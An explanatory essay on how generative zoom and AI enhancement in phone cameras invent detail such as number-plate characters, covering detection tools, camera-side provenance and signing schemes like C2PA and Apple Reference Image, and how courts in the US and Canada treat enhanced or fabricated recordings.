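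The same article describes a case closer to the zoomed number plate. Activists shared pictures in which AI had "unmasked" immigration officers, although such software tends to invent facial features. Somebody chose to add those faces, and the masks in the originals show that the camera never recorded them, so an editor can refuse to print the pictures. The editor may have no such clue when a phone has already sharpened a distant face or number plate. A newspaper can dismiss a photographer who breaks its rules, but it has no such power over a phone's manufacturer, and it can enforce a ban on invented detail only if somebody can detect it.

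## Can anyone tell which details were recorded?

Invented detail is hard to find in a finished picture, but a camera could mark it fairly easily, because during capture its memory briefly holds the picture from both before and after the generative step. Viewers can give recorded details their usual weight only if they can identify them, and that depends largely on whether manufacturers keep a record of what that step changed.

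### Inspecting the finished picture

Viewers find it hard to recognise even a whole video as genuine. In the German experiment on deepfake claims, viewers were on average undecided about whether one genuine clip was real, even though they had just read the politician's apology. People do much better when they can compare a picture with the original. Participants in Rocafort and colleagues' test, who had the original next to the upscaled version, largely agreed about whether the upscaler had changed the picture's meaning.

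Viewers may also be unable to spot an invented character on a number plate, because a false 8 can be drawn perfectly. It need not contain a visible mistake, such as the extra fingers people often look for when they try to spot AI images.

Forensic software looks for traces that people can't see, such as the faint noise pattern of a particular sensor or the regularities that JPEG compression produces. In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ten detection programs with their own, 2CAP. The programs had to sort 3,200 pictures, 800 from each of four groups: straight from a camera, restyled by AI, changed locally by AI, and wholly synthetic. The table gives F1 scores for five of the eleven programs. An F1 score combines how many of a group's pictures a program finds with how often it is right when it assigns a picture to that group. A perfect score is 1.

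| Program | Overall | From a camera | Restyled | Locally changed | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2CAP | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AIDE | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| D3 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| GAPL | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| TruFor | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weakest programs did badly at least partly because their developers had built them for a different task, usually labeling pictures as real or fake. The strongest programs had the most trouble with genuine camera pictures, which matter most to someone whose real photograph is in dispute.

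2CAP's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Li and colleagues point out that 2CAP had extra training, that they had looked at the test pictures during earlier development, and that the four groups came from different mixtures of sources. All the restyled pictures came from a single collection, so a program could score well by recognising that collection. The programs were also compared by AUC, a measure of how well a program separates groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a collection of synthetic and real pictures that was new to 2CAP, it scored 0.86, while GAPL, which had done badly at sorting, scored 0.996. On an unfamiliar set of camera pictures, 2CAP had the worst score of the eleven programs.

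In *Signing Right Away*, a proposal for secure cameras, Jang (2025) adds that detectors perform worse on pictures that a website has compressed and on pictures from generators that are new to them. Test scores are also a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm in ordinary use, because three quarters of the pictures in this test were altered or synthetic. Suppose a program catches 90% of altered pictures and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. If only one picture in a hundred is altered, about 92% of its alarms will be false.

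### What a real-or-fake verdict leaves out

Even a perfect detector would be awkward to use on the resident's zoomed photograph if it could only label images "real" or "fake". Labeling the photograph "fake" would cast doubt on the car, which the camera did record, while labeling it "real" would lend support to a plate number that the software may have made up. Li and colleagues object to the single label "fake" because it confuses how a picture was processed with whether it is accurate.

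2CAP examines these two matters with separate networks. The first looks for traces of the camera. The researchers trained it to give similar numerical descriptions to pictures from the same camera, and different descriptions to a photograph and its AI-edited version. Since both versions show the same scene, the network can't tell them apart just by recognising what is in the picture. The second, an existing network, describes the content of the scene.

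The researchers compared questioned pictures with trusted originals. Lightly processed camera pictures scored high for both camera traces and content. AI restyling, such as changing the colour temperature or blurring the background, destroyed the camera traces but preserved the content. Scores for local changes varied more because the changes ranged from making a small repair to replacing a large area.

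The zoomed plate doesn't fit any of the four groups well. The car was really there, so the picture isn't synthetic, and nobody inserted or removed anything. Generative processing would probably weaken the camera traces and leave the street looking much the same, so the picture would score like a harmless restyling even if three characters on the plate had changed. Li and colleagues warn that a high content score doesn't rule out small local edits. They also present the four groups as reference cases, not a complete list, and the benchmark wasn't built from phone zooms.

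With a trusted original, 2CAP can also draw a map of suspicious areas. It divides both pictures into patches and gives each patch i of the questioned picture the score

$$M_i = 1 - \max_j \, \mathrm{sim}(p_i, q_j)$$

where p_i is the description of that patch, q_j is the description of patch j in the original, and sim measures how alike they are. A patch with no close match anywhere in the original gets a high score. Li and colleagues note that the map can miss changes to repeated objects, because a changed patch may match a different part of the original. This could matter for plates. If a B became an 8 and the same plate had a genuine 8 further along, the false character might find its match there.

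The researchers gave the scores and maps to general-purpose AI models and asked what had changed in 400 pairs of pictures. With this help, the share of correct answers rose from 84.4% to 89.8% for GPT-4o and from 73.1% to 77.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have long since overtaken both. The researchers then applied a made-up policy that rejected changes to people and other sensitive content but accepted most others. Human reviewers had rejected only 35 of the 400 pairs, and the assisted models caught between 71% and 94% of those. The policy is only an example, but it shows how an editor could first ask what changed and then decide whether the change matters. An editor with a zoomed photograph from a stranger can't use this method, because it needs a trusted original for comparison.

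### What a camera could keep

The simplest way to record invented detail is to map where it might be. Punnappurath and colleagues, whose work Masud and colleagues describe and build on, proposed that the camera compute a mask during capture and save it with the photograph. The mask has one value for each pixel, which shows whether the AI step may have invented what is there. A police officer could open the zoomed picture, see that the mask covers the plate but not the car, and know to rely only on the car.

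One way to make such a mask is to subtract the picture before the AI step from the picture after it, and mark every pixel where the difference exceeds a threshold. This measures how much the software changed the picture, which isn't quite the same as how much it invented. A large change may only be a sharper edge that the data fully support, while a few slightly darker pixels can close the gap in a 3 and make it look like an 8. So the threshold would have to be low for text, even if that marked a lot of harmless sharpening elsewhere.

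A mask can show an officer which characters to doubt but not what the camera had before it changed them. Masud and colleagues therefore worked out how to recover the earlier picture from a small amount of saved data. When the camera takes a photograph, it still has both the picture x that went into the AI step and the picture y that came out. A small network, the encoder, turns y into 64 numbers for each pixel. A second small network then uses those numbers and the pixel's position to predict the difference between y and x. With Φ for the encoder and Θ for the second network, the recovered picture is

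$$\hat{x} = y - \Theta(\text{position}, \Phi(y))$$

The researchers first trained both networks on many pairs of pictures. For each new photograph, they briefly retrained Θ on that photograph's x and y, then saved both networks in the file. The networks take up 180 kilobytes, including 127 for the encoder. Anyone with the file can run them to see roughly what the image looked like before the AI step.

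To show how much the saved data help, Masud and colleagues also trained a much larger network to undo the AI step without saved data. They measured accuracy in decibels, where higher is better. The table also converts the results into a typical error per colour value, on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

| Test | Without saved data | With 180 KB saved |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged photographs | 32.3 dB (error about 6) | 33.0 dB (about 6) |
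| Enlarged text | 27.2 dB (about 11) | 31.3 dB (about 7) |
| Brightened dark photographs | 23.0 dB (about 18) | 36.3 dB (about 4) |

The saved data made a large difference for text and dark pictures but hardly mattered for ordinary enlarged photographs. Masud and colleagues explain that several different originals can lead to the same processed picture. Text could come out equally sharp whether it started with more blur or less, and no one can tell from a brightened photograph how dark the original was. By the data-processing inequality, that information can't be recovered from the finished picture alone, so it has to come from something the camera saved. The recovered versions of the altered plate, the face and the QR code all came close to the originals.

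The method also helps an investigator because the researchers trained it only to minimise squared error. When the input is ambiguous, it tends to produce a blur, so it is unlikely to replace one false character with another. In the earlier example of an 8 or a B, a good recovery would give the officer back most of the weak evidence in the blur and remove the false confidence from the sharp character.

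The experiments don't show that the method is ready for phones. The extra training took about three seconds per picture on a powerful desktop graphics processor, and the researchers didn't try it on a phone. Because they had no access to the intermediate pictures inside real cameras, they used public research models and small test sets of 50 to 200 pictures. Their error figures are averages over whole pictures, so a recovery could score well while getting a tiny plate wrong.

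A manufacturer could also save the earlier picture itself, as Google does with the second file on recent Pixel Pro phones. This need not take much space when the AI step is a zoom. A 12-megapixel picture that software has enlarged to four times its original width and height comes from a 0.75-megapixel crop, which would probably fit in a few hundred kilobytes. The networks save more space when the camera processes a picture without enlarging it, as in low-light enhancement.

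Someone could alter any of these records, a problem that Masud and colleagues leave for others to solve. A forger could erase part of a mask, or replace the saved networks with others that "recover" a different plate number. Such a false record might deceive people more effectively than a sharp but wrong plate, because it would look like the original evidence.

### What a signature covers

A digital signature lets people detect such changes. The signer's software reduces the file to a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It then uses a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature for that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from the private key and belongs to this exact file. The check doesn't show whether the file's contents were true when the signer signed it.

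C2PA, the main industry standard, uses signatures to protect provenance, a record of where a file came from and what people or software did to it. The record is a list of statements, called assertions, and a hash ties the list to the picture. According to C2PA's guidance, every standard record must include at least one action, such as a camera capturing the picture, an AI model generating it, or someone opening an existing file to edit it. Readers also need to know whose signatures to accept. In slides for the news-industry body IPTC, Quinn (2025) describes a programme that checks whether cameras and software meet security requirements, as well as an official list of trusted signers that was to replace a provisional one.

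For partly generated pictures, what matters most is when the camera signs. If it signs after the generative zoom, the signature protects the false "608" just as it would have protected the true "GQB". An accurate record could warn readers that a generative zoom had processed the picture. But unless the record also included something like a mask, readers still wouldn't know whether the third character came from the sensor.

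Signing late also gives a forger more time to interfere. Jang explains that signing software can only authenticate the pixels it receives, and most devices don't protect the connection between the sensor and the processor. Shops openly sell adapters that turn a computer's video output into the kind of signal a camera sensor sends. An attacker could connect one to a phone's circuit board in place of the camera and feed in a synthetic video, which the phone would sign as its own recording.

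Private keys can also leak. Jang mentions that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the internal software of Canon and Nikon cameras, which compromised the makers' older authentication systems. In 2025, researchers found a way to make Nikon's C2PA system sign fake pictures with valid certificates, without stealing a key or photographing a screen. Nikon revoked all its C2PA certificates and suspended the service, so photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their certificates too.

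Provenance records can also expose the people who make recordings. World Privacy Forum, a research group, describes C2PA as a way to share detailed, machine-readable data about content and its creators. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, has published a report on how such records could aid surveillance. Someone who films soldiers at a checkpoint may need viewers to believe the video but not be able to find out who made it.

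### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple tried to solve several of these problems with Reference Image, a camera mode introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. In its technical account, Apple (2026) criticises C2PA systems for signing pictures too late and for tying them to a device or person. Apple has a rival product to promote, but Jang also criticises the late signing.

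Photographers have to switch the mode on. The sensor then restarts in a state where its internal software can't modify the pixel data. It signs the raw readings immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives them, so any later change would break the signature. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds that each sensor generates a private key in the factory and never releases it, while Apple certifies the matching public key. A separate security chip signs information that the sensor doesn't have, such as the focal length and the edges of a digital zoom.

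The system dates a picture using signed time records from Apple instead of the phone's clock. The phone collects a record every 15 minutes on average, and the latest one before the capture proves that the picture isn't older than that record. After the capture, the phone collects another, which proves that the picture existed by then. If the resident's phone had a record from 18:00, took the picture at 18:10 and got the next record at 18:11, anyone could later verify that the picture was taken between 18:00 and 18:11. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), an offline phone can add the later record afterwards. If the phone was offline for three days, the records might therefore show only that the picture was taken sometime during those days.

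The result is what Apple calls a secure digital negative, which stays on the phone. To get a viewable picture, the user must send the negative to Apple's servers. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone, and then demosaic, tone-map and compress the image. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple as saying that experts can examine the software that does this to verify that it doesn't alter the negative. The user then has an ordinary photograph, which anyone can edit, and a reference image to compare it with.

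Apple's service signs the finished reference image, and every reference image carries the same signature, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, writes that the system can verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone, but Apple lists preventing outsiders from linking pictures this way as a core requirement. Apple itself must be able to link them in some form, because it can revoke every picture from a particular sensor.

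Apple can also revoke a single picture. Its servers use an AI model to check whether the raw data have the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor, and if one sensor produces too many suspicious pictures, Apple can revoke them all. This would have helped Nikon, which had to withdraw everyone's certificates. Apple keeps how the model works private. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help forgers, but it might also make it hard for photographers to contest a revocation.

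Reference Image would help with the resident's photograph mainly by not enhancing it. The reference image of a distant car would still contain colour values that demosaicing had estimated, but no characters from a generative model. If the plate was too small to read, everyone could see that it was unreadable.

Few disputed pictures will have a reference image soon. TechSpot reports that the mode works only with the main camera, not the telephoto lens that people are more likely to use for a distant plate. It isn't available on older iPhones. Apple (2026) said that at launch people in China would not have the feature, and people in the European Union could view and develop reference images but not capture them. Gregory says that once the user has developed a negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the user recovers it. The original sensor data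 would probably be gone if a court asked for it six months later.

### A genuine photograph of a fake

Suppose someone shows a fake picture of the car on a large, sharp screen and photographs the screen in Reference mode. This is called recapture. The photo's signature is valid even though the scene is fake, because the sensor did register that light, the time records are correct, and Apple's servers have changed nothing. The Reddit user who tested Samsung's moon photos did much the same thing for an honest reason, photographing a blurred moon on a monitor.

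A signature from the sensor can establish that a picture's details came from light and not from a generative zoom, which is what an investigator needs to know about a partly generated picture. It is much weaker against outright fabrication, because a forger can photograph a screen showing any picture they like. Such a recapture still records the scene in front of the lens, which in this case is the screen.

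Some recaptures are easy to detect. A phone that measures depth can detect that a street scene is flat, and photographs of screens often contain faint patterns from the screen's pixels. But researchers have trained an image generator to compensate in advance for the way a screen and a camera change a picture, and their signed fakes often got past both deepfake and recapture detectors. Gregory writes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for recapture, although specialist camera apps have long done so. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers raised the same problem soon after the launch and also objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

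The evidence also depends on Apple to certify the sensors, supply the time records, run the servers, hold the signing key and decide which pictures to revoke. Habgood-Coote would probably say this supports the view that recordings always needed a trustworthy practice behind them. Still, Apple isn't testifying about the car. Like the neighbour who says that a thermometer works, it vouches for the instrument without knowing what was in the street.

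Gregory's assessment is favourable overall. He calls the system "a serious piece of engineering" and the most reliable method yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality, and praises Apple for separating trust in a picture from the identity of the photographer. He knows the subject well, since he helped build early apps for verified photographs and worked on the principles for C2PA. Apple also briefed him before the launch, and like everyone else at that point he was mostly judging a design. Nikon's system also looked sound until somebody outside the company tried to fool it, so attacks by independent researchers would be better evidence than his assessment, especially attempts to extract a sensor's key or to get a good recapture past Apple's checks.

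Signature methods may also be broken in the future. A large enough quantum computer, for example, could break RSA, which is widely used. TechSpot reports that Apple's final signature combines RSA-3072 with a newer method, ML-DSA-87, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. If a system relied entirely on a method that was later broken, a forger could sign new fakes and backdate them to years before the break, so a signature would no longer show that an old picture was genuine.

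### Pictures that nobody signed

A successful signing system could make life harder for people who don't use it. How much depends on how common signing is. Write a for the share of genuine pictures that carry a valid signature, and b for the share of fakes that carry one, for instance through recapture. The likelihood ratio of a missing signature, for the claim that a picture is genuine, is

$$\frac{P(\text{unsigned} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{unsigned} \mid \text{fake})} = \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

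If photographers sign 1% of genuine pictures and forgers can't sign any, a genuine picture is 0.99 times as likely as a fake to lack a signature, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery. If photographers sign 90%, the ratio falls to 0.1. A picture with 9 to 1 odds of being genuine before anyone checked for a signature would then be slightly more likely to be fake if it had none. A guilty politician could ask why, if the video was real, nobody had signed it, which would be a new and more reasonable-sounding version of the liar's dividend.

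A missing signature is a reason to doubt a picture only if the photographer could have signed it, and people with older phones or in countries where the feature isn't available could not. A viewer who sees the picture on social media usually won't know which phone took it, and the website may have removed the signature along with the rest of the file's attached data. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 in the United States, so suspicion will often fall on pictures taken by people with less money. Gregory and others first argued for verified cameras partly because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. If only some witnesses can afford these cameras, signatures might protect their footage but make everyone else's easier to dismiss.

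Adoption figures would show how serious this problem is if they counted the pictures people sign, not just the phones that can sign them. They should also separate professional photographers, who may expect a dispute, from everyone else.

Watermarks may help a little with files that have lost their attached data. Apple announced that it would add SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to most pictures edited with Apple's AI tools. The mark is in the pixels, so it can survive when a website strips out the attached data, although Jang warns that compression or cropping can damage it. A watermark on the resident's picture would show that AI had been used somewhere in it, but not whether AI had drawn the plate.

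To tell recorded characters from invented ones, viewers need a record made automatically at the moment of capture. The resident who photographed a fallen tree, and only noticed the car a week later, had no reason to switch on a special mode. Engineers have already built most of what such a record would need, including masks, second files and sensors that sign their data. If a large manufacturer's cameras saved a signed copy of every photograph from before the generative step, and websites stopped discarding that copy, anyone who doubted the plate could look at what the sensor had captured.

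## Can institutions still rely on them? Courts and police investigations

Few disputed pictures come with a saved copy of what the sensor captured, so courts and police usually have to decide what to do with the finished picture. If Habgood-Coote is right that people have always made recordings trustworthy by checking and punishing one another, courts should cope fairly well, because they do a lot of both. Accounts based on the camera's mechanism give less reason for optimism. Cross-examination can bring out other evidence about which car was in the street, but it can't restore the information the phone discarded about the plate.

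### Two ways to admit a photograph

In American federal courts, a party who wants the jury to see a photograph must first authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. A judge who suspects that a video is fake will usually still admit it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is.

There are two main ways to authenticate a recording. *Deepfakes on Trial*, a 2023 law review article by Delfino, calls the first the pictorial communication theory. A witness who knows the scene testifies that the picture fairly shows what they saw. The witness doesn't need to have taken the picture or know how the camera works, because in law the picture only illustrates the testimony.

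The second route, the silent witness theory, is for events that no available witness saw, such as a burglary that a security camera recorded in an empty shop. The party has to show that the process that produced the picture is reliable, perhaps by having a technician explain how the system records and stores video. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) allows this kind of proof, but the rule is under discussion. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an official memo from October 2025 that considered the criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability. The memo warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simpler machine evidence.

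Generative capture weakens the silent witness route, which depends on showing that the recording process produces accurate results. A phone at 60x zoom may record parked cars accurately and small lettering badly, so an engineer couldn't honestly say, without qualification, that its results are accurate. Rule 105 partly addresses this by letting judges admit evidence for one purpose and not another. A judge could tell the jury to use the resident's photograph to decide whether a car was in the street, but to ignore the characters on its plate. Jurors may find that hard once they have seen a crisp number.

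The other route may be worse, although it looks safer. The resident saw the street and can truthfully swear that the photograph shows it fairly. Unless a lawyer asks whether the resident could read the plate with their own eyes, the jury will see the number in a photograph backed by sworn testimony, even though that testimony doesn't cover the number. The resident may even come to remember the number after looking at the picture many times before the trial.

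In a talk summarised in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), the Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn suggests that judges make the witness route stricter by accepting only witnesses who were at the scene, as a minority of courts already do. That would help against fabricated videos, but not in the case of the plate, because the resident was there.

### Enlarged, enhanced and fabricated video

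At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin in November 2021, a prosecutor wanted to enlarge drone video on an iPad by spreading two fingers. The prosecution said the footage showed Rittenhouse pointing his rifle at people before the first shooting, which would have damaged his claim of self-defence. His lawyer objected that Apple's software used artificial intelligence to generate a prediction of what was there. Judge Bruce Schroeder told the prosecution to prove that it didn't, and gave them a short recess to find an expert. They couldn't find one in time, so the jury watched the footage without the iPad's zoom. Schroeder later let jurors see enlarged stills that a state crime laboratory had prepared.

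The lawyer was probably wrong about the iPad, since ordinary enlargement adds no detail, although it can still mislead when a dispute is about a few pixels. Four years later, his description would have fitted the Pixel 10 Pro's zoom quite well. The dispute also shows how much the burden of proof matters. His objection succeeded without evidence, at least for a while, because the other side had no engineer at hand.

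*Washington v. Puloka* (2024) involved a video that had been changed with AI. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges after a shooting at a bar near Seattle in 2021. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he said he had fired in self-defence and hit the bystanders by accident. A bystander had filmed the shooting on a phone, and the jury was already going to see the original ten-second clip. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the defence also wanted to show a version that its expert, a videographer, had put through an AI editing program from Topaz Labs. The expert said the original had low resolution, motion blur and blocky edges.

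Judge Leroy McCullough applied the Frye test, which some American states use for scientific evidence. It requires a method to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. The program was popular among filmmakers, but McCullough decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it, as Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports. He wrote that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", as quoted by Gizmodo. He also feared that the enhanced version would confuse eyewitness testimony and lead to a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the software, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

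McCullough's ruling seems right, but the case was unusually easy. The jury lost little when the enhanced version was excluded, because the original was available, and lawyers could question the person who had chosen to enhance it. When a phone does the processing itself, a court may have no original and nobody to question. A court that followed the ruling strictly might throw out good evidence that a car was in the street because the characters on its plate were unreliable. More likely, no one would raise the issue, since the resident would testify as an ordinary witness and the Frye test would never come up.

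In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted fabricated videos of supposed witnesses. Judge Victoria Kolakowski wrote that the people in them were monotone and "generally robotic", according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. She could compare two suspicious exhibits with a third that seemed to be a real recording of the same woman. In passages that EDRM quotes, she noted the lack of facial expression and the looping video. At a June hearing, one plaintiff said that some of the witnesses were dead or that she couldn't contact them. Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves, and in September she dismissed their case as a punishment.

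According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the data attached to one video indicated an iPhone 6 Plus running an old version of Apple's software. Kolakowski pointed out that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, needed a much newer phone and system. That was a sensible way to test the plaintiffs' story, but other courts should be careful about using the same test. A phone without Apple Intelligence can still run machine-learning models in its camera, as Samsung's moon photographs showed in 2023. The data attached to a file can also be false, which is presumably why she treated its accuracy as an assumption.

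Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes the case as possibly one of the first documented attempts to pass off a deepfake as genuine evidence in court, or at least one of the first to be caught. The fake was poor even by 2025 standards, so the case is weak evidence of how well judges would detect a good one.

### Where the proposed federal rules stand

The federal judiciary has been considering one new rule for AI output and another for deepfakes, but it had adopted neither by late 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explained the gap that the AI rule, Rule 707, would fill. When an expert witness relies on an AI program, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that the expert's methods are reliable. But if a witness who merely "pressed the button" presents the output, such as a facial recognition match, it isn't clear that anyone has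 to show that the program works.

In August 2025 the committee published for comment a version of Rule 707 that applied the tests for expert evidence to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* summarises the objections. The American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, feared that the rule could cover ordinary surveillance footage. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 was already enough, and others worried that only rich litigants could afford the experts.

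In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead with that version and revised it for further study. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. A party offering AI output would have to notify the other side and show that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

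The committee's examples don't include cameras, but the draft could arguably cover a generative zoom. A forensic analyst who testified that a blurred plate read "608" would be giving expert opinion. When a phone draws "608", the image in effect contains the same opinion without any reasons. The requirement of sufficient data would then be very useful, because the party offering the image would have to show that the captured pixels were enough to determine the characters. But people can't give notice of AI processing they don't know about. A broad reading might also require an expert for any photograph that a learned model had cleaned up, much as the trial lawyers feared.

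As the law firm Baker Botts describes the draft rule on deepfakes, 901(c), someone who calls a recording fake would first have to offer some evidence that AI had fabricated it. The party relying on the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The present standard is lower, and the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording authentic. The *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) says that by May 2026 the committee had worked on a possible deepfake amendment at six meetings.

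Rule 901(c) would work poorly for the photograph of the plate. To make the first showing, the car's owner would need evidence about processing inside someone else's phone. Even if the owner had that evidence, the resident could easily prove that the photograph was authentic, because nobody had fabricated it.

LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving slowly toward shelving the project.

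### Do courts need new rules?

Delfino argues that courts need new rules for deciding whether a recording is real. She imagines a clear security video of a robbery in which the robber has your face and voice, although you weren't there. Under the present rules, a jury would probably see the video and then decide whether it was real. She would give that decision to the judge, who could hear experts before any juror saw the video. She would also have the judge instruct jurors on how to use recordings and limit lawyers' attempts to exploit the existence of deepfakes, because she worries that jurors may start to distrust genuine evidence too.

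Pfefferkorn disagrees. She points out that courts were dealing with double-exposed photographs in the 1860s, and that the rules have been flexible enough for every kind of forgery since. Lawyers also have a strong reason not to submit fakes, because they could lose their licence for knowingly offering false evidence. She says that courts have also rejected unsupported claims that genuine recordings are deepfakes.

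She also relies on a survey of federal judges from January 2026. Only 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) had faced a challenge claiming that evidence was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). Starling Lab adds that only five of the 15 thought rule changes should be considered. The low rate of challenges is a good reason not to rush rule changes, but it doesn't include fakes that fooled everyone, because nobody would have challenged them.

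A Texas case shows what such a count can miss. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal indictment that relied on fabricated recordings from a confidential informant. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the recordings. The rule-makers learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

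In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) assume that fakes will one day cost nothing and match genuine recordings in every respect, so that no expert or detector can help. This is a harder case than either side of the debate usually considers. Even then, they argue, courts would be in much the same position as in the early twentieth century, when they already had to deal with lying witnesses and easily falsified pictures. Each party can question where a recording came from, who had a reason to fake it, and how well it fits the other evidence. The three expect jurors to become better judges of recordings as they stop trusting them automatically.

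I find this persuasive for fabrication, at least where both sides have competent lawyers.

 

The resident has no motive to lie and no false story for cross-examination to expose, so questions about honesty or custody of the file would only make the plate number seem more reliable. It would help to ask how far the phone was zoomed in and whether the resident ever read the plate directly. Any lawyer can ask these questions under the present rules, but only one who has heard of generative zoom is likely to.

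Generative capture therefore seems to need a smaller change than either draft rule would make. Proskauer mentions a proposal from New York City's bar association to handle AI evidence under the existing rules on pretrial disclosure. For a phone photograph, this could mean handing over the original file, any non-generative version, and the phone's model, software version and zoom level. This would take little effort, and nobody would have to call the resident's photograph a fake.

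Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would treat an AI program's statements as hearsay. Hearsay law generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would use its existing exceptions to decide which of the program's statements to admit. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of an officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. No rule directly forbids that testimony. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. It is also unclear whether a character that a camera drew would count as a statement.

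### Canada's approach

Canadian courts admit recordings by both of the American routes. Under a test from 1968, a photograph must represent the facts accurately and be fair, with no intention to mislead, and someone must be able to verify it on oath. The resident's photograph easily meets the fairness requirement, and the resident can verify most of it, but the plate may not be accurate enough. In 1996 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Nikolovski* that video can also serve as a silent witness, even when an eyewitness contradicts it, according to ASIS International's *What’s the Verdict on Digital Evidence?* (2005).

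*Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Council published guidance on digital recordings in October 2026, with checklists for judges. The guidance isn't binding. Lee (2026), a defence lawyer, explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that under the guidance judges should assess three things separately: whether a recording is what a party says it is, whether it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and how much it matters alongside the other evidence. Under this approach, the resident's photograph can be authentic and reliable about the car but unreliable about the plate.

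The guidance tells judges to find out whether the original of an enhanced recording is available, and whether the enhancement only made things clearer or filled in missing information. It also warns that technology can seem more precise than it is. Judges can ask the same questions about a phone's own processing, but someone has to tell them that the phone processed the recording.

The guidance treats claims of fakery much as Pfefferkorn does. It cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 case in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. Someone challenging a recording needs something more specific, such as unexplained edits or a missing original. If the phone used generative zoom, its model and the zoom level might be specific enough.

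Ontario is also preparing binding rules for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a draft under which a court could require a party who acknowledges using AI to identify the system, its training data and its inputs. Material that a court finds to be undisclosed AI-generated content would be presumed inadmissible. That presumption makes sense for a deepfake, but if the final rules also cover photographs that AI generated only in part, an honest resident could have the whole photograph excluded, including the car, for failing to disclose something they didn't know.

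### Before a case reaches court

Evidence rules mostly govern trials, but a wrong plate number can do harm much earlier. Police can follow up a lead that no court would accept as proof, and they often should. If a zoomed picture makes one of fifty cars somewhat more likely than the others, police can reasonably check that car first, but not arrest its owner on that basis. If the number then goes into a database or an AI-drafted report without the picture's zoom level, the next officer may assume a witness read it.

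Faces are even riskier, because a search of a large enough photo collection will usually find someone who resembles an invented face, and the resemblance will then look like confirmation.

Members of the public have already mistaken an AI-generated face for a real one. In January 2026 an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Videos showed the officer in a mask, and people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate pictures of him without it. Posts with the invented face also gave a name, and people accused at least two men with that name, a newspaper publisher in Minnesota and a gun shop owner in Missouri, neither of whom had any connection with the shooting.

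AI-enhanced images can mislead police as well. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released blurred pictures of a man it wanted to identify, and people posted versions they had sharpened with AI. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of these, and later added a note that AI appeared to have enhanced it. The blurred original was better to circulate, because someone who knew the man could recognise his build and clothes without being put off by a face that AI had altered.

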